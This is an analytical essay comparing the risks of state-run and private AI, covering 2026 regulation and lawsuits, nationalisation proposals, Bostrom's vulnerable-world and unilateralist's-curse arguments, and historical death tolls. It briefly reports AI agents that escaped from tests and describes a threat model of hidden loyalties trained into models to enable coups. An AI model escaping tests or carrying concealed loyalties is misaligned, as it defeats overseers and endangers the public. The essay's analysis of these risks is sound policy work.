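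On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone until 1 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first American use of export controls on an AI model. Later in June, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

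Lawyers have questioned the order against Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit and notes that the administration had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes officials for acting after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The June order also had all three marks of what Kapoor and Narayanan call an extraordinary intervention: it anticipated harm that had not happened, burdened people who were not directly responsible, and bypassed normal lawmaking.

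The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but kept it from the public (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. The administration has a lot of power over the companies, but voters and courts can't easily tell whether it follows its own rules.

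Europe has a clearer legal basis for checking companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in an account carried by Reuters, that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If so, the Act would not apply to the tests during which the 2026 break-ins happened.

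A new EU directive also makes developers liable for defective AI systems even without proof of carelessness, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI. California's law on the safety of the most advanced models took effect in January, and New York's takes effect in 2027.

Meanwhile the companies face ordinary law:

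- Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) also counts more than a dozen private suits.
- The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
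- Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in November to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

None of these cases has yet shown how much a court would award in damages or what it would forbid. Models that anyone can download remain the least regulated. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

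### Harm from a machine that obeys

Courts, elections and lawsuits depend on people who will enforce the result against those in power, or at least refuse to help them ignore it. Rulers have always needed the help of many people, who could refuse to give it. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

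Surveillance also used to require many people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants, not counting informers. Language models let a government read messages and transcribe calls with far fewer people. The Human Rights Watch report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined a police app from Xinjiang, where the authorities had detained perhaps a million Muslims. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or rarely talking to their neighbours. The harm came from the authorities' aims, since the system worked as they intended.

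Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without broad cooperation. They describe three dangers:

- a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader;
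- someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems, which might pass it on to the systems they later help to build;
- a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

A head of government is best placed to carry out the open version, with the authority to order the systems and a pretext for deploying them. A company's chief executive has neither soldiers nor legal authority, but could be better placed to carry out the hidden version. If the company supplied models to a country's armed forces, a loyalty planted in training might survive the handover, even if the company could no longer see how the military used them. The paper therefore treats company leaders as possible plotters.

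A company could perhaps seize power by force, but its easiest route is to use the state's own weapons. It could instead try to build its own force. The East India Company conquered much of India with a private army, though it did so under a royal charter and over many decades. A modern government would probably notice a technology company buying armed drones in bulk.

The report analyzes what could happen. No coup has yet depended on AI, and present systems can't replace an army. But the report's remedies apply to plotters in companies and in governments. Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, though a government that insists on complete obedience from its models gives up this protection. Developers can also let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities so that no single one has a monopoly.

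Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, sees the same tension in government control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Having fewer projects reduces the chances of a reckless release or malicious use, but it gives more power to whoever controls the remaining ones. Rivalry between states could also become more hostile than rivalry between companies. Herd leaves open whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

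### Who should own the companies

By the summer of 2026, American politicians were arguing about public ownership of AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that developers trained their models on the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, so the wealth built on that work should belong to the public. He also objects to letting a few billionaires make decisions about humanity's future with "virtually no democratic input".

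Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would take half the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders' office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5% dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

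Other proponents of nationalization reason differently. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would wait for the companies to fail financially. The government would then turn their research arms into national laboratories under Congress, and regulated utilities would run the computing centres. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. He attacks Anthropic for backing a bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, as if the bill permitted smaller disasters. This is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't excuse harm below it.

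In R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer opposes both full nationalisation of AI companies and smaller public stakes in them. He expects that officials would favour some companies over others, companies would court politicians, the United States would lose ground to rivals, and governments would pressure companies over what their models may say. His best evidence is that the administration recently used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar power over an AI company could press it to change a model's answers.

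He also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines in the industry's interest until its chairman, Alfred Kahn, helped dismantle it. The example supports his point about capture, but it also shows a government correcting itself after about forty years.

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) think Sanders's tax would probably breach the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation. More relevant to premise 4 is their argument that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's own shares. The FAA already has a version of this conflict because it both operates and regulates air traffic control.

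Some on the left share part of the worry. According to an article in Jacobin (2026), the assumption that state control would bring democratic control "borders on pure fantasy". The companies' own interest in the idea is another reason for suspicion. OpenAI's Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake before Sanders announced his bill, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI later proposed to hand over 5%. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) suggests that the owners expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in stock.

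The form of ownership would also determine whom a victim could sue. A company with the government as a shareholder can normally be sued like any other company, so Sanders's bill need not weaken liability, though Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* recommends an explicit rule that a public stake brings no immunity. But if a laboratory became a federal agency, as Schneier and his co-author propose, someone harmed by its model would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and the government could argue in its defense that releasing the model was a policy judgment.

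## Comparing worst cases, frequency and expected harm

Lawsuits, elections and public ownership affect how often AI systems fail, but ranking state and private AI by risk also requires an estimate of how much harm each failure causes. The ranking by worst case can differ from the ranking by expected harm.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Five states each run an AI system that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 years on average, killing 100 million people each time. Private groups run 10,000 systems, each of which fails once in a million years on average, killing one million people each time.

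| | State systems | Private systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 5 | 10,000 |
| Average time between failures of one system | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| Deaths per failure | 100 million | 1 million |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 0.05% | 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Here, state AI's worst case is 100 times as large as private AI's, and its expected harm is five times as large. But a private disaster is about 20 times as likely in any given year. Over a century, the chance of at least one private disaster is 63%, against 5% for a state disaster. The most likely outcome over a century, with a probability of about 60%, is at least one private disaster and no state disaster. People who lived through such a century would have good reason to conclude, wrongly, that private AI was the greater danger.

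Small changes to the numbers reverse the ranking by expected harm. If private systems failed ten times as often, they would kill 100,000 people a year on average, twice as many as the state systems. The two sides also come out level if a small share *q* of private failures reach the size of a state failure:

0.01 × (100 million × *q* + 1 million × (1 − *q*)) = 50,000

This gives a *q* of about 4%. The weak form of the argument, which compares only worst cases, is even more fragile because it fails if any failure of private AI could kill 100 million people, however unlikely that is.

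Private systems that depend on the same supplier could share a flaw. If that flaw made 100 of them fail together, they would kill as many people as one state failure, but the average number of deaths per year would stay the same.

Expected deaths also don't measure how easily a civilisation could recover. A civilisation could recover more easily from a hundred disasters that each kill a million people, spread over 10,000 years, than from one that kills 100 million in a week. Anyone who cares about recovery therefore has reason to give the worst case more weight than expected deaths alone would give it.

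### Why the number of actors matters

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts civilisation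 as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, twelve times the death toll of the state failure in the invented example.

Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about 8,000 such people, and destroying hundreds of cities would be enough to devastate civilisation. He thinks persuading half of the residual to give up would cut this kind of risk by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology, and the number could be anywhere from one to many thousands. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one.

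This is the best argument for worrying about private AI even if each private system is weak. But Bostrom also describes a vulnerability that involves only a few powerful actors. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect, whichever nuclear power struck first would survive, so each would have a reason to strike first. He lists AI among the technologies that might create such incentives. The hypothesis therefore supports concern about both private and government AI, though Bostrom leaves open whether it is true.

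The number of actors matters even if none of them wants to do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* well-meaning actors, any of whom can carry out a project alone. The project's true value is *V*, but each actor sees only *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the result looks positive. If *F* gives the probability that an error falls below a certain size, the chance that one actor wrongly approves a harmful project is

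*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the project's true value is one standard deviation below zero. A single actor makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. Even a project four standard deviations below zero, which almost everyone would recognise as terrible, has a 27% chance of going ahead if 10,000 companies can each decide alone, compared with under 0.02% for five states.

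The calculation assumes independent errors. Companies that read the same research and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes, so 10,000 companies may behave more like a few dozen independent ones. Actors can also compensate for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they proceed, though a company that expects a rival to go first may find this hard. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if projects are as likely to be good as bad, four actors should each proceed only if the project seems at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing.

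*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people tend to cite the curse to stop others from acting. The model partly supports this objection, because having many actors almost guarantees that somebody will carry out a good project. Where any one party can block a project, as in the UN Security Council, the curse works in reverse and too little gets done. Independent action is therefore valuable when society can undo the mistakes, but it can't always do so. Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm, and Australians never managed to get rid of them.

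### Concentrating control

Bostrom's general remedy combines strong governance between countries with the preventive policing that Thierer criticised. In his most extreme example of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can dispatch the police or a drone.

Such a system would be a government-operated AI with reach over everyone, which is what the four-premise argument warns about. Bostrom says his paper barely discusses the disadvantages, but he concedes that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also notes that stronger control at home might make war between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on the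 modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one world system prevented all the private failures, saving an average of 10,000 lives a year, but that its own failure would kill a billion people. To prevent more deaths than it caused on average, it would have to fail less than once in 100,000 years, which is more than ten times as long as any government has lasted.

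In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object to concentration for a different reason. They consider a single American project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI far more capable than people. Satellites could easily find the site, and China would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, whether it feared that the United States would become dominant or would lose control of the AI.

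Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that states in a race would be careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. With today's population, that would be about 24,000 expected deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a chance of losing control above 10%. Even at 10%, that would be 800 million expected deaths if the loss of control killed everyone. If they are right, the example's failure rate for states is much too low.

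### What states, companies and private groups have done

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel made the best-known estimate of how many people governments have killed. He coined the word *democide* for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents, in which he included deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines but not soldiers' deaths in battle. He counted 169 million such deaths from 1900 to 1986. His website, *20th Century Democide*, later gave 262 million for the whole century, about six times the number who died in combat.

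Most of the increase came from two decisions about what to include. Rummel counted the Chinese famine under Mao as intentional, which added 38 million deaths, and included another 50 million for European colonies. The famine figure is near the top of the range of estimates, and whether the deaths were intentional is a matter of judgment.

The genocide scholar Barbara Harff wrote in 1996 that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She later became more sympathetic, since few killers keep accurate records and Rummel did report ranges. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's Yugoslav figures against demographic research and concluded they were unreliable because they rested largely on hearsay and claims by highly biased authors.

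Even half of Rummel's total would be 131 million, and no company or private group has deliberately killed anything like that number. But governments differ widely. Harff points out that Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian countries, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Democratic Sri Lanka killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while suppressing a rebellion in 1989 and 1990. She attributes the greatest death tolls, including those in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology.

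Figures for deliberate killing are a poor guide to accidents, where the gap between states and private actors is smaller. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,800 people in 1984, and many estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000. The failure of the Banqiao dam and others nearby, which the Chinese state had built, killed between about 26,000 and more than 200,000 people in 1975, perhaps two to fifty times as many as Bhopal. Rummel's total for deliberate killing by states is at least thousands of times the toll of the deadliest attacks by terrorist groups, such as al-Qaeda's on 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people.

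The largest private toll came from tobacco, an ordinary product that the World Health Organization estimates killed 100 million people in the 20th century, more than a third of Rummel's total for governments. States share the responsibility because some own cigarette makers, including the largest, which is Chinese. Smokers also chose to buy cigarettes, though many did so before they knew the danger, which companies had hidden. A list of sudden disasters would omit this harm, and a list of AI disasters could similarly omit gradual harm from ordinary products.

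### Two weapons programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what a state's resources make possible. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and produced anthrax and smallpox in forms suitable for weapons. It expanded even after the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money for a private group. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive non-state programme yet uncovered. The cult's attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed and killed nobody, but Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter it.

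Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

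The Soviet programme was vastly more capable than the cult and could have killed millions, but its confirmed death toll is not vastly larger. An accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992, which fits the complaint in premise 4 that states can hide their failures. The historical record is a poor guide to the worst case because governments have never used some of their most destructive weapons on a large scale.

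### Corporations as a test case

In 2022 Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, used corporations to question a common argument that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to that argument, a system with abilities far beyond a person's and goals that differ from humanity's would either wipe people out quickly or gradually take control of the future. Corporations can do many things that no individual can, and their goals often conflict with the public's, yet no corporation has done either. So either great ability and conflicting goals are not enough to produce a catastrophe, or the argument has left something out.

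If Grace is right, people should worry less about a rogue AI, whether a company or a government runs it. But the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and governments have come much closer to both outcomes. They built nuclear arsenals and had several false alarms, and some seized enormous power and used it to kill millions of their own people. However, no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever.

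The reply seems to support the claim that states are more dangerous, because the most powerful organisations have done the most harm. It also weakens the corporate record as evidence. Companies have no nuclear weapons partly because governments would not let them, and a company that began to rival a major state would probably meet resistance. Their relatively good record might therefore be due more to government restraint than to anything about companies, and we cannot infer from it what they would do without that restraint.

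AI systems could also replace the people whose refusals restrain public and private organisations, so the record of human organisations may make either kind of AI look safer than it is.

### Whether AI weakens the link between resources and destruction

In the past, destructive power depended heavily on money, materials and staff, so states had far more of it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could let small groups carry out attacks that only great powers could manage before. For cyberattacks, they cite Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and took exceptional expertise to write. Defenders of power grids and water systems are often slow to install software fixes, because some machines must run continuously and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business.

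Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, explain why governments would find it harder to contain AI than nuclear weapons. Making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and spies and inspectors can watch for the equipment that makes them. A reactor can produce electricity without the steps that produce bomb material, but there is no similar way to separate a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons. Copying a model also takes almost no effort. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. The main physical control is over the advanced chips needed to train a leading model, but it is of little use once the finished model is free to download.

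The link remains, though. A lack of practical skill seems to have held back both Aum's biologists and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. Cyberattacks need much less physical work, so AI probably weakens the link sooner there than in biology.

AI also strengthens states. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, besides tracking submarines, it could produce elaborate military deceptions or help design a missile defence that removes an enemy's ability to retaliate. AI could therefore allow smaller groups to do great harm and also increase the greatest harm a state could do. In the invented example, the comparison would depend on whether the share of private failures as large as state failures approached 4%, and on whether state failures grew at the same time.

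### Estimating failures that have not happened

Nobody can check rates like those in the example against experience. If a system has run for *n* years without failing, a standard statistical rule puts its yearly failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that each of five similar state systems fails less than once in 10,000 years would therefore take 30,000 years of combined operation without failure, or 6,000 calendar years. The 10,000 private systems would need only 300 calendar years to support their much lower rate, because there are so many of them. Both calculations assume that the systems never change, but AI systems change every few months.

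*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple model from insurance. Disasters happen at random at an average rate of λ per year and do an average harm of ξ, so expected yearly harm is λξ. After *N* disasters in *T* years, the estimate of λ is *N*/*T*, and its variance is that estimate divided by *T*. One disaster in a century therefore gives an estimated rate of 1% a year, with a standard error of 1%. If there were no disasters, the estimate and its standard error would both be zero, which would justify complete confidence that no disaster can happen.

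Nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those known to God alone. They warn of the *Lucretius problem*, the tendency to assume that the worst past event is the worst that could happen.

One proposal is to move events from the unknown group into the imagined one. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of insurance specialists estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with earlier ones, publishes the result and repeats the process. The separation matters because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and the estimators can give it a probability close to zero.

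A US government terrorism insurance programme has already asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta that contains 100 pounds of TNT and spreads radioactive caesium over part of the city. These estimates mainly cover the size of the loss, but the ranking of state and private AI depends just as much on frequency.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate that, without such exercises, an analyst who notices a share π of an imagined risk underestimates it by (1 − π)λξ. In the invented example, an analyst who noticed half the risk from the state systems would miss 25,000 expected deaths a year. But this result depends on assuming that the specialists' errors average out to zero, and without real disasters nobody can tell whether they do. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that disasters may come in clusters or set one another off, and that attackers, or an AI trying to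 avoid detection, could learn from published scenarios.

Comparing states with companies adds another bias. Novelists and military planners have imagined nuclear wars for 80 years, whereas stories about a failure at a company's AI supplier are more recent and less common. The side with more scenarios will tend to have a larger total, even if the actual risks are equal. Governments also keep many of their near misses secret, so specialists may have the least information about the systems with the largest worst cases.

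The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the ranking. If each estimate of expected harm in the invented example could be up to ten times too high or too low, state AI could be anywhere from 500 times as dangerous as private AI to one-twentieth as dangerous.
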